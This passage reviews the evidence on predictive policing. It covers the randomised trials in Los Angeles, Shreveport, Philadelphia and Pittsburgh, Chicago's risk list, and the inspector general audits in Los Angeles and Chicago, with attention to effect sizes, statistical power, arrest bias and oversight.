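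The algorithm's boxes contained 4.2% of the target crimes on the days they were used, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes on their days. But the analysts set a fairly low standard. In the Southwest division, the analyst did no better than a simple count of the past week's crimes would have. The analyst mostly picked places with recent crimes, so only 27% of the boxes reappeared the next day, compared with 97% of the algorithm's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from using a full year of records, which a simple tally could also do. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on past data in which statistical models beat ordinary hot-spot maps, but they did not include a year-long tally in the trial.

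To estimate the effect on crime, they related each day's target crimes in a whole division to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes:

Y = μ + βX

Y is the number of crimes that day, μ is the number expected with no patrol in the boxes, X is the patrol time in minutes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute. On algorithm days β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes. Patrols averaged 31 minutes per box per day. At that level, the estimate is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a fall of 7.4%. On analyst days β was −0.00047, which corresponds to a fall of 3.5%. By 2019, however, officers in Los Angeles were spending little time in the boxes.

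Only the algorithm's figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that the algorithm did better than the analysts. The standard errors, which measure how much each estimate could vary by chance, were 0.00043 and 0.00051. Combining them gives the algorithm's advantage of 3.9 percentage points a 95% range from about 14 points better than the analysts to 6 points worse. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two, although they say in their introduction that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented.

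The 7.4% figure has another weakness. The random draw decided which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time between calls, and they probably had more time on days with less crime. Longer patrols would then coincide with less crime even if the patrols had no effect. Comparing algorithm days directly with analyst days avoids this problem and shows little difference. In Foothill, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 a day on analyst days.

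Most of the researchers also had a stake in the result. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, and three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board, as they declared in the acknowledgements. The other two worked for police forces that took part. The team projected that the algorithm would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year compared with not patrolling the boxes at all. They projected that the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million, so by their own estimates only about half of the saving came from using the algorithm instead of the maps.

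### Arrests in the Los Angeles boxes

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the same trial to test whether the algorithm's maps had changed whom police arrested. Across the three divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of people arrested hardly differed between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 70% of the time). Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

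| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the places the algorithm chose. Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and about the same in the other two divisions. The explanation is reasonable, but they counted crimes of every type, not just the burglaries and car crimes that the algorithm forecast. If officers in a box discovered a drug offence and made an arrest, the crime and arrest counts would both rise, so the ratio could stay level even though the patrols had caused the extra arrests.

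The ethnic mix of people arrested inside the boxes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40). But officers made twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analyst's, so they arrested many more Black and Latino people there. In Southwest, they arrested 158 Black people in the algorithm's boxes and 71 in the analyst's. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly, but the boxes accounted for only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days, so the totals are weak evidence about what happened inside them.

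Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether the arrests were already biased. If officers carrying either map arrested Black residents at twice the rate that the residents' offending would justify, the bias would be the same on both kinds of day, and comparing the days would not reveal it. The study also compared one set of boxes with another, so it could not test what happens when a department starts sending officers to boxes.

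They also had no data on stops, searches or short detentions, which are much more common than arrests. They thought the maps were unlikely to have led to more stops, because total arrests had not risen. If stops had increased, they reasoned, a smaller share would have ended in arrest. But that share would probably fall if officers began stopping people on weaker grounds. Arrests inside the boxes doubled, so by the same reasoning, stops there may have risen too.

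### Shreveport's monthly maps

In 2012, Shreveport's police ran a trial of a forecasting model that their own staff had built. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Six police districts took part in matched pairs, with one district in each pair chosen at random to use the forecasts. Staff produced new forecasts each month, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database of policing research.

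Both groups of districts had overtime money for special operations against property crime. Officers in the three forecast districts used maps of high-risk blocks, while those in the other three went to places with recent property crimes. As in Los Angeles, the trial compared a statistical forecast with a more conventional map. The evaluators found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts.

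However, the trial was a weak test. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) report in *Was the pope to blame?* that crime would have had to fall by 30% for the trial to detect an effect. Few police programmes reduce crime that much, so the result rules out a very large benefit, but the programme may still have had a smaller, useful one.

During the trial, making the maps by hand took a lot of time, recruiting officers was difficult, and the police commands did not settle on one way of acting on the forecasts. According to Sunlight Foundation's *The benefits of data in criminal justice* (2015), officers in the forecast districts worked on relations with residents and gathered intelligence, partly through low-level offenders and offences. A map of likely burglaries could therefore bring more police attention to people suspected of minor offences. If crime had fallen, these tactics could have been as much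 the cause as the forecasts.

### Three ways to patrol in Philadelphia

In 2015 Ratcliffe and colleagues compared three ways for officers to use crime forecasts. The forecasts came from HunchLab, a rival to PredPol that combined past crimes with information such as the time of year, nearby buildings and household income. The researchers randomly divided twenty of Philadelphia's police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the day's forecast boxes at roll call and visited them when they could. The second group added a marked police car that did little except patrol the boxes, and the third added an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group policed as usual, without access to the software.

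The property crime phase ran for three months in the summer, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day. After a break, the researchers reassigned the districts at random and ran a second phase on violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The software had to pick three boxes in every district every day, including districts where crime was unlikely. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring. Both rules made the forecasts less accurate.

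Researchers who rode along saw that officers could not stay inside a box the size of a city block, especially among one-way streets. The team therefore counted crimes in both the boxes and the surrounding cells. The table compares each group with the districts that made no changes.

| Patrol method | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call notice only | 11% higher | 56% higher |
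| Notice and marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Notice and unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The plausible effects of marked cars on property crime ranged from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The chance of a property crime in the eight hours after the marked car left was also about 40% lower (p = 0.07), so there was no sign that offenders had waited for it to leave.

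The most useful lead from the experiment is that a visible car may well deter thieves better than a notice at roll call. Officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, which makes the result for the unmarked-car group harder to interpret. Ratcliffe and colleagues had no financial interest in the software. They did not set out to test whether it outperformed an analyst, and their results cannot show this because the experiment included no analysts' maps.

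### Why small boxes make weak trials

Forecasting software can direct patrols to a few blocks for a few hours. This precision is part of its appeal, but it leaves researchers with very few crimes to count. In the Philadelphia trial, the areas studied in the five comparison districts had 68 property crimes in the first phase and 24 violent crimes in the second.

Suppose that 20 crimes would normally happen in a set of boxes during a trial, and that patrols prevent a quarter of them. The researchers would expect 20 crimes in the comparison boxes and 15 in the patrolled ones. But the typical random variation in the difference between the two counts is about √(20 + 15), or 5.9, which is more than the expected difference of 5. They would have only about a 13% chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers usually aim for a chance of 80%, known as the trial's statistical power, and to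 reach it here they would need about 220 crimes in the comparison boxes.

Low power also makes positive results less reliable. In a small trial, an estimate usually has to be larger than the true effect to reach statistical significance, so significant estimates tend to be too high. The 7.4% fall in Los Angeles may be overstated for this reason.

Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated the statistical power of the Philadelphia experiment for the boxes, excluding the surrounding cells. Property crime occurred in the boxes on 3.3% of days in the comparison districts and 1.3% of days in the marked-car districts. Over 90 days in five districts, those rates equal 15 and 6 district-days with a crime. The chance of detecting a true 60% fall in crime was only 14% by a standard formula and 25% by simulation.

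The title of Taylor and Ratcliffe's paper refers to Pope Francis, whose visit to Philadelphia in September 2015 kept the police from running the property crime phase for longer. They found that doubling the number of days would hardly have increased the trial's statistical power, because the researchers had assigned whole districts at random, and more days in the same ten districts cannot even out the lasting differences between them. Using marked cars in all fifteen treatment districts would have raised the power to 24% by the standard formula. Running the trial in a city the size of London, with 46 districts in the comparison, would have raised it to 32%.

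Enlarging the patrol areas was the only single change that raised statistical power to at least 80%. With areas fifteen times the size, power was 85% by the standard formula, and based on the simulations, five times the size might be enough to reach 80%. Both calculations assume that crime rises in proportion to the area and that one car remains as effective across the larger area. Taylor and Ratcliffe accept that a car would have less effect over a larger area, but they estimate that a trial could still detect a considerably smaller fall in crime. The drawbacks are that more people would live under the extra patrols and a department would lose some of the precision it bought the software for.

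### Violent crime in Pittsburgh

A year-long experiment in Pittsburgh found clearer benefits. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones into two halves with similar areas and histories of violence. Officers received a list of forecast hot spots for one half of each zone, alternating halves every week. For comparison, the researchers also forecast hot spots in the other half but did not share them with the police.

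The list had 36 hot spots at any time, covering 0.5% of the city. Half were "chronic" hot spots, which the researchers found by averaging the past year's violent crimes in each cell. The other half were "temporary" hot spots, where a small neural network predicted violence was likely to rise above its usual level. Officers patrolled each hot spot for an average of 35.5 minutes a day.

The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison hot spots, a difference of 25.3%, which implies totals of about 71 and 95. On those totals alone, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. The main analysis, which also accounted for the number of patrols each hot spot received, gave much stronger statistical evidence (p < 0.001). Officers chose which hot spots to patrol most, which could have distorted this result, but the researchers found no sign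 that officers favoured either the more violent or the less violent ones. Crime fell slightly in neighbouring cells, so it did not appear to have moved there.

The experiment compared extra patrols with usual policing, so it supports sending extra patrols to forecast hot spots but does not show that software finds those places better than an analyst. The chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24 crimes, and a department could find those with a spreadsheet. Before the experiment, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had tested ten forecasting methods on past data. When police could cover no more than 3% of the city, the one-year average captured the largest share of violent crime. A version of the earthquake-type model was among the weakest methods, though PredPol's developers had tested theirs on property crime in Los Angeles. The neural network did spread the patrols more widely, as the temporary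 hot spots covered 9.0% of the city over the year and the chronic ones only 1.8%.

There was significantly less violence after foot patrols, but not after car patrols. The researchers expected foot visits to last about 15 minutes and car visits about 5. In Philadelphia, marked cars spent hours in and around their boxes, which may explain why their results looked more promising, although those results were for property crime rather than violence.

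Pittsburgh police made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Department policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid crackdowns on minor offences, whereas officers in Los Angeles had chosen their own tactics. Brantingham and colleagues counted every arrest in a Los Angeles box on the day, so the two cities' totals are not directly comparable, but the Pittsburgh result shows that police can patrol forecast hot spots without arresting many people. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that further research would have to rule out other harms from more frequent contact with police.

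### Chicago's first list

There is less evidence on person-based forecasting. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, in which the police department referred the people at highest estimated risk of gun violence to local police. The study was quasi-experimental because the department chose people by estimated risk rather than at random, so differences between people on and off the list could reflect existing differences between the two groups as well as the effects of police action.

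This RAND evaluation found no fall in gun violence. The think tank R Street Institute adds, in an overview of predictive policing, that the people the programme listed as being in danger were more likely to be arrested than the comparison group, but no less likely to be shot. Police may have used the list to look for suspects, though the listed people may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure.

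The overview contrasts Chicago's use of its list with focused deterrence, in which police and community groups warn people at high risk of violence and offer them practical help. Most of the two dozen evaluations in one review found that these programmes reduced violence. Focused deterrence also targets a small number of high-risk people, so the problem in Chicago may have been what happened to the people on the list more than the idea of having one. The Chicago evaluation covered only the first version of the list, not the later scores.

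### What reviews conclude

Some police departments reported good results without a randomised trial. After Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime there fell by 8% and 9% while it rose in the zones without the software, according to the R Street Institute. With so few zones, it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of other differences between them. The institute's overview also describes falls in crime in several cities that used risk terrain modelling, which maps risky features of the surroundings. Those cities designed their response around the features they found, so the results reflect the whole programme, not just the map's accuracy.

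Reviewers have mostly found too little evidence to determine the effects of predictive policing. A 2018 National Academies report, quoted by Taylor and Ratcliffe, concluded that there were too few rigorous studies to judge either the software or the police tactics that went with it. Meijer and Wessels (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, found that some studies reported less crime and others no effect. They also wrote that there was no empirical evidence for the claimed drawbacks. That claim is fair only if it refers to harm measured in the field, since researchers had already used real police data to simulate feedback loops.

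*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a larger review by Youngsub Lee, Ben Bradford and Krisztian Posch, found that only six of 161 studies of place-based tools had tested a tool in the field. The other 155 had tested forecasts on past data, which can show whether a forecast is accurate but not whether acting on it prevents crime. In slides presenting the review, Lee and colleagues said that some of the field tests had shown a benefit, but they answered "Not there yet" to the question of whether it was strong enough to outweigh the concerns about surveillance and bias.

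The reviewers included only tools that combine several kinds of data, which would exclude PredPol, and finished searching in September 2022. They recommended more randomised trials that also measure whether crime moves elsewhere, and a serious effort to persuade officers to carry out the patrols. They also argued that police who want access to other civil data should first show that those data forecast crime significantly better than crime records alone. The Pittsburgh results suggest including a one-year average of crimes in each cell in that comparison, because it is easy to compute and hard to outperform.

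## Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago

Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago examined forecasting tools in everyday use, rather than in field trials where researchers help run the patrols. The inspectors general also had a legal right to police records that outside researchers could not get. The Los Angeles review came out in March 2019 and the Chicago one in January 2020.

### The campaign in Los Angeles

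The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that campaigns against police surveillance, published a report on the city's forecasting programmes in May 2018. According to The Intercept (2018), the coalition drew on residents' testimony, a survey and newly released police documents. It argued that police stops fell mostly on a small part of the population, and that the programmes sent a disproportionate share of police to neighbourhoods that had long been heavily policed, in a "racist feedback loop".

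The coalition wanted to abolish the programmes rather than improve them. The summary on the Community Resource Hub's page for the coalition's report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), rejects "transparency" and "oversight" as goals. Yet in its MoveOn petition, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, the coalition demanded both that the city dismantle the two programmes and that the inspector general audit them to expose human rights violations. These demands are compatible if the audit is meant to produce evidence for abolition, but inspectors usually recommend improvements, as the inspector general did in this case.

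On 24 July 2018 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian panel that oversees the LAPD, held a special meeting on data-driven policing. The coalition, the ACLU of Southern California, the inspector general's staff and police commanders gave presentations. On 14 August the board voted for a review. Shane Murphy Goldsmith, the commissioner who proposed it, said it would examine how well the programmes worked and how they affected communities of colour, according to Resist's *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*.

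The board's motion covered Operation LASER, PredPol and ELUCD, a company that surveyed people on their phones to measure public trust in the police. ELUCD had no contract with the department, and the inspectors did not examine its data. The motion left out licence plate readers, which speakers had raised in July. Courthouse News noted that the review also omitted a third data-driven tool, the Suspicious Activity Program.

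### What the Los Angeles inspectors could open

The Los Angeles city charter gives the Police Commission's inspector general the same access to police information as the commissioners. According to slides from the Office of the Inspector General, it can also enter any LAPD building, open documents and recordings, and compel any employee, including the chief, to submit to an investigation. The office is independent of the police chain of command and can start an investigation without permission, but the commissioners can stop one by a majority vote in public.

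For its 2019 review, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General read the programme's written materials and the public's submissions to the board. It met senior commanders, interviewed police staff on visits to eight of the 21 police areas, and analysed the LASER database, the bulletins on chronic offenders and the records of patrol time. Its list of methods includes no interviews with people the programme had targeted.

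### Who became a chronic offender

The department could produce only two documents on how to choose chronic offenders and follow up on them. Neither specified which crimes counted as violent, how to decide whether someone was a gang member, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. One suggested that officers who saw a chronic offender "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go". It added that stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations", though the inspectors pointed out that the law requires this in all situations.

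Each area filled the gaps in its own way. Among the eight that the inspectors visited:

- Five took informal referrals from officers, and three of these worked out the points afterwards so that they could enter the person in the database.
- Two did not use the points system at all.
- Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although LASER was meant to reduce violence.
- Four had a practice of sending people a letter about their selection.
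- Two did no follow-up, while another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day.

Police could therefore look for someone daily or forget about them, depending on the area that had listed them. The inspectors thought some areas had good reasons for departing from the design. A few had stopped circulating bulletins, apparently in response to public concern. But informal referrals bypassed the documented check that was supposed to justify putting someone on the list.

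The database held 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018. A tick box marked 234 of them as active and 403 as inactive but recorded no dates, so the inspectors could not tell how long anyone had been designated a chronic offender. Of the 637 people, 112 had zero points, apparently because some areas had relied on referrals. The highest score was 101, and about 59% of people had 25 points or fewer.

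News coverage of the review emphasised the finding that 44% of chronic offenders had at most one arrest for violent crime. The figure covers only the 255 people whose records broke down their points by category, and 34 of them had no such arrest. The inspectors calculated arrests by dividing each person's violence points by five. Under the 2017 rules, these points counted only the last two years, so someone with an older record of violence could appear to have none. If a record followed the original rules, 5 points could stand for one violent crime or for ten. The finding shows that the scores often did not reflect the run of recent violent arrests the programme was supposed to look for, but it does not show that 44% of the people had little violence in their past.

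About half of the 255 people had no gun-related arrests counted in their scores. Several had between 20 and 45 points from "quality police contacts" alone, a category with no cap.

The inspectors also checked 101 active cases, taking the two highest scorers and the three lowest in each area that had enough people. They found people already in custody, people with only non-violent arrests, and scores that were missing or appeared to be wrong. The number of such errors in the whole database is unknown, because the inspectors picked extreme cases. They asked for every bulletin but received none for 42 of the 101 people. The department had no rule about keeping bulletins.

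Only nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins used the approved format, which included a printed notice that the bulletin gave no grounds for a stop. One area's early bulletins told officers to stop the person. Later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", which encourages officers to decide on the stop first and look for a legal reason afterwards.

### What officers did with the list

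To find out how the programme affected people, the inspectors classified all 2,250 updates that officers and analysts had entered in the database. About 34% described arrests and 14% described traffic or pedestrian stops. Another 20% described attempts to contact someone, including through parole or probation checks, and officers could not find the person in about 70% of those cases. A further 9% described attempts at surveillance, which failed about as often. Nearly half of the people in the database had one update or none.

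The inspectors concluded that the programme's direct effect on most people appeared limited. This is plausible for people with few or no updates, as long as officers recorded what they did. It is much less certain for the rest, because the inspectors could not determine for about half of the entries whether LASER had led to the activity. The record would have been the same whether an officer stopped a man after seeing his face on a bulletin or by coincidence.

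They also searched for related complaints and uses of force. One complaint appeared to arise from a person's selection as a chronic offender, and seven more, involving four people, might have. One less serious use of force seemed connected to LASER. These numbers are small for 637 people, but people can't complain about being on a list if they don't know they are on it, and letters made up only 7% of the updates.

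### Comparing the list with arrests

The database did not record race, so the inspectors looked it up for each active person. They then compared the 233 people (one appeared twice) with 82,808 arrests for murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| Group | Active chronic offenders | Arrests for serious violence, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
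| Other | 1% | 5% |

The two columns are roughly alike. According to MyNewsLA, coalition members had argued that parole records and gang labels worked as "proxy" data for race, because Black and Latino people make up a large share of parolees and people labeled as gang members. The table offers some reassurance on this narrow question, since the points for parole and gang membership did not push the Black share of the list above the Black share of violent-crime arrests.

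However, like the study of arrests in the PredPol trial, the comparison cannot detect bias in the arrests themselves. Analysts relied heavily on arrest records to compile the list, so biased arrests would raise the Black share in both columns. The inspectors also left out the 403 inactive people, most of whom the department had presumably treated as chronic offenders at some point.

The inspectors would have learned more from two other comparisons. They could have compared the list with victims' descriptions of the people who robbed or attacked them, since these do not depend on whom the police arrest. They could also have checked whether Black, Latino and white people with similar criminal records were equally likely to be put on the list, but this would have required clear selection rules, which the areas did not have.

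### Parked cars in the LASER zones

In 2018 the department recorded 138,498 hours of patrol time, or dosage, in its 40 LASER zones. Just over half of this came from cars that were not in service. The department counted them because even an empty police car may deter crime. But zones in Hollenbeck, Southwest and Hollywood each contained a police building, so every car parked there added to the total. The inspectors estimated that these cars contributed up to about a third of the year's dosage.

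Excluding the out-of-service cars, police spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone. They spent the largest share of that time, 39%, at the scenes of calls, where they would probably have gone anyway. Activities officers started themselves, such as stops and extra patrol, took about half an hour per zone per day.

The inspectors then compared patrol time with violent crime. From 2017 to 2018, patrol time in the zones rose by 5%, and violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. A difference of one percentage point is too small to credit to the programme, especially since analysts had drawn the zones around places with unusually high crime, where crime tends to fall back anyway. In seven areas the zones did better than the rest of the area, and in six they did the same or worse, which is about what chance would produce. Violent crime also did not follow patrol time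 from quarter to quarter. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower, but in the fourth quarter patrol time was 17% lower and violent crime was 9% lower.

The department's best evidence for LASER came from Newton, where the programme began. Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that helped design it, reported that murders there fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. It also found that violent crime had fallen significantly in Newton but not in 18 other areas. The fall in murders happened in one area over one year, and the inspectors knew of no later study there or in any of the other areas that adopted the programme. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures.

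### Visits to PredPol boxes

To review PredPol, the inspectors downloaded a month of vehicle-location records from the company's website. In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less, about as long as it takes to drive past. The most-visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. A third of the boxes received three visits or fewer.

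These visits came to about 1,293 hours, or roughly two hours a day in each of the 21 areas. In the Los Angeles trial of 2011 to 2013, officers spent about 31 minutes a day in each of twenty boxes, or more than ten hours a day per area. In everyday use, each area therefore received less than a fifth of the patrol time it would have had in the trial, which estimated that crime fell by 7.4%. If each minute still prevented as much crime as the trial suggested, the patrols would have prevented less than one crime a week in each area, compared with 4.3 in the trial. This estimate is optimistic because the trial also targeted burglary and the 2019 hours included cars at police buildings.

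The inspectors thought such short visits were unlikely to have had much effect on residents. If so, the visits were probably also too short to deter many thieves. The inspectors could not tell from the records what happened on the longer visits, the roughly 5% that lasted more than ten minutes. These may have included stops, radio calls or time parked at a station. On five visits recorded as lasting more than ten hours, the officers were mostly elsewhere, according to their logs.

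The department had no reliable measure of how much time officers spent in the boxes. It mainly used a dashboard built by Palantir, which required officers to enter a code when they arrived at a box and close it when they left. PredPol's own system used the cars' locator devices. For 2018, the dashboard recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and PredPol's system recorded 901, while in Harbor the figures were 9 and 373. According to the dashboard, city-wide patrol time rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018 and vehicle crime fell by 3%, but the inspectors did not take the analysis further because the two systems differed so much.

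They could have tested the forecasts without any record of patrol time. For instance, they could have counted how many of a month's car thefts happened inside the forecast boxes, and how many happened inside the same number of boxes with the most thefts the previous year. The review includes no such test. It summarises the two published studies of the Los Angeles trial without mentioning that PredPol's founders were among the authors.

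### Recommendations and replies in Los Angeles

All the recommendations allowed the department to keep its programmes. If police continued to target individuals, the inspectors wanted board-approved written rules that set no minimum number of names and limited how often officers could contact someone. They also wanted police to tell people they had been selected and let them appeal. They suggested restricting any such programme to high-risk people on parole or probation whose terms already allowed searches. For the place-based tools, they recommended keeping police buildings out of the zones and boxes and resolving the conflict between the two sets of hours. They called for regular public reports and asked the department to look for opportunities for independent researchers to evaluate each programme.

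The department told the inspectors that it had offered the tools to areas as part of a general toolkit, and that areas had adapted them to their needs. It had already suspended the chronic offender programme in August 2018 and was drafting a narrower version without points for gang membership or police contacts. Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the coalition, told MuckRock that she had not known about the suspension and that it had come without public notice (*Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*).

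In a memo to the board on 5 April 2019, the police chief, Michel Moore, went further and ended the use of chronic offender bulletins. He also promised new manuals incorporating the inspectors' recommendations, according to Government Technology's *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit*. He would not suspend PredPol. At the board's next hearing, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked him, "Why not push the pause button?" Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. That disadvantage was probably small, since the inspectors had found that officers spent little time in the boxes.

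Garcia complained that the review ignored the programmes' effect on human and civil rights, the people they had targeted and the activists who had asked for the investigation. "This is 10 years of people's lives that they have been screwing with," she said. The criticism is mostly fair. The review mentions that the coalition spoke at the July meeting but not that it had requested an audit. Goldsmith had promised findings on communities of colour, but the inspectors' evidence on this came almost entirely from police department files. Interviews with some of the 637 people might have revealed stops and visits that the database did not connect to LASER.

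In its written response, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told the department to stop legitimising the programmes by trying to "reform" them. In a 2020 letter, it cited the inspectors' "inability to audit" PredPol as a further reason to drop it. This overstates the problem. The inspectors did audit a month of visits, but they could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime, even though it had been in use for eight years. The law professor Andrew Ferguson viewed the review more favourably, crediting it with exposing problems and calling for one every year.

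### Chicago's review begins late

The City of Chicago's *An Ordinance in Relation to Police Oversight* (2016) created a deputy inspector general for public safety, who decides what to examine and so needed no order to begin the Chicago review. In Los Angeles, the police board could have stopped that city's review by a vote. The Chicago deputy has full access to information that the police and other city agencies hold or control, and every city employee must cooperate. Nobody who has worked for the police department can hold the post. The city can remove the deputy only for cause, and the city council must approve the removal if the deputy contests it at a hearing.

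In March 2018 the Chicago Office of Inspector General announced that it would evaluate the accuracy, integrity and use of the data behind the Strategic Subject List, including whether police respected civil rights in using it. In August 2019, during the review, the police told the office that they intended to shut the programme down. Their federal grant was about to end. They closed the programme on 1 November, and the review became an advisory on how to finish the closure properly and avoid repeating the same mistakes.

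The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General examined the last two of the programme's six versions. The fifth version of the list had scores for almost 400,000 people, and the sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, sorted 313,513 people into tiers of risk. The office's staff analysed police dashboards, arrest reports, training material, police orders and emails to the mayor's office. They interviewed people from the police, the sheriff's office and RAND, as well as Miles Wernick, who worked on the model at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of algorithms.

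### Scores that did not change

The office's first concern was that the scores were "unreliable". According to a footnote, the office meant that they were unfit for operational use and had not tested them statistically. The main problem was that the scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people first arrested after the calculation had none. Someone shot in 2017 had the same score as before the shooting. Each score was an 18-month forecast, so the forecasts expired in February 2018, but police still had access to them for almost another year.

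The office also found missing ages, criminal activity recorded after a person's death, and people listed with more gun arrests in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected only a small percentage of people, but a missing age could matter a lot to the person because age had so much influence on the score.

The model counted arrests that did not lead to a conviction. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", the official name for a warning visit to a person's home, and under a police order anyone who had received one could face tougher charges if arrested again. A man arrested in 2015 but not convicted might therefore face a harsher charge in 2018 partly because of that earlier arrest. The office recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without a conviction differently. It did not take a view on whether arrests alone help to predict shootings.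 They may well help, since a person can be in danger whether or not a court convicts them, but a department can use such a forecast to offer help without also using it to decide charges.

The programme was partly meant to find people at risk of being shot, but a person arrested for a minor offence could have a score while a shooting victim with no arrests had none.

The advisory also notes that people with scores had a similar demographic breakdown to arrests in the city. This is true almost by definition, because everyone arrested in the period received a score. The comparison reveals even less about bias than the similar one in Los Angeles, where analysts had selected the people. The advisory does not show who received home visits or tougher prosecution by race and score, which would have been more useful.

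### Misunderstandings and missing controls

Some of the people who used the scores misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member. The police's own data listed 64,947 of the 398,684 people in the fifth version, or 16.3%, as confirmed members. An officer who shared the commander's belief would have taken any score as evidence of gang membership, when it meant only that police had arrested the person at least once.

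The department had written training material for commanders only once, for the third version. That material described an input that the fifth version no longer used. Two commanders told the office that they knew of no formal training. Several senior staff said that the scores were only for choosing whom to visit at home, although police orders also allowed their use in selecting people for tougher prosecution and in the department's gang strategy.

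Every sworn officer, whatever their job, could see the scores, and nobody monitored how officers used them. The sheriff's office had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, and prosecutors sometimes received them in case records, although police staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access. Emails to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score. None of these agencies had guidelines on what a score meant. Interviews alone would not have revealed this sharing, which is a good argument for giving inspectors legal access to the records.

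### No test of the model

Neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though a federal grant extension required an evaluation of the fifth. By the time RAND published its study of the first version, the department was using the fifth. Critics and police were therefore arguing over evidence about a list of a few hundred people, while officers were using a different model that scored several hundred thousand.

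The inspector general's office did not test whether the scores were accurate, although it had an unusual opportunity to do so because they had stayed the same for so long. It could have taken the scores from August 2016, counted who was shot or arrested for a shooting over the next 18 months, and checked whether people with high scores were involved more often. It could then have compared the model with a simple rule, such as ranking people by age and by whether they had been shot before. Police visits and prosecutions might have changed the outcome for some high scorers, but the test would still have been a much better check of accuracy than an inspection of training materials and dashboards.

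Examining the model itself would have been harder. In August 2019 the department did not have a copy and did not expect to receive one from the university team until late November, after it had closed the programme. The deputy has a right of access to what city agencies hold or control, which may not include a model that a contractor keeps. The department had spent ten years on the programme without being able to run the model on its own.

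### Chicago's reply

The Chicago Police Department accepted the recommendations for closing the programme. It still had to update some written orders and remove scores from its files, and legal rules on preserving evidence prevented it from altering some records. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* records that, for future models, the department agreed to write a policy with a clear purpose. The department did not address the recommendations on data quality, training, outside access, continuous evaluation or long-term planning.

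Karen Sheley of the ACLU of Illinois said the department should never have used the databases and should now be open about the tools it was still using. The inspector general's office had recommended that police check whether any evidence supported the other methods officers used to identify people at risk of violence.

The 2016 ordinance requires the police to answer the deputy's recommendations in writing within 60 days, describing what they will do or explaining why they refuse. If at least three members of the city council ask, the council's public safety committee must request that the head of the department appear at a hearing to explain the response. When the city's civilian complaints office recommends disciplining an officer and the police superintendent does not respond in time, the recommendation takes effect automatically, but the ordinance has no equivalent rule for a recommendation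 about a forecasting model.

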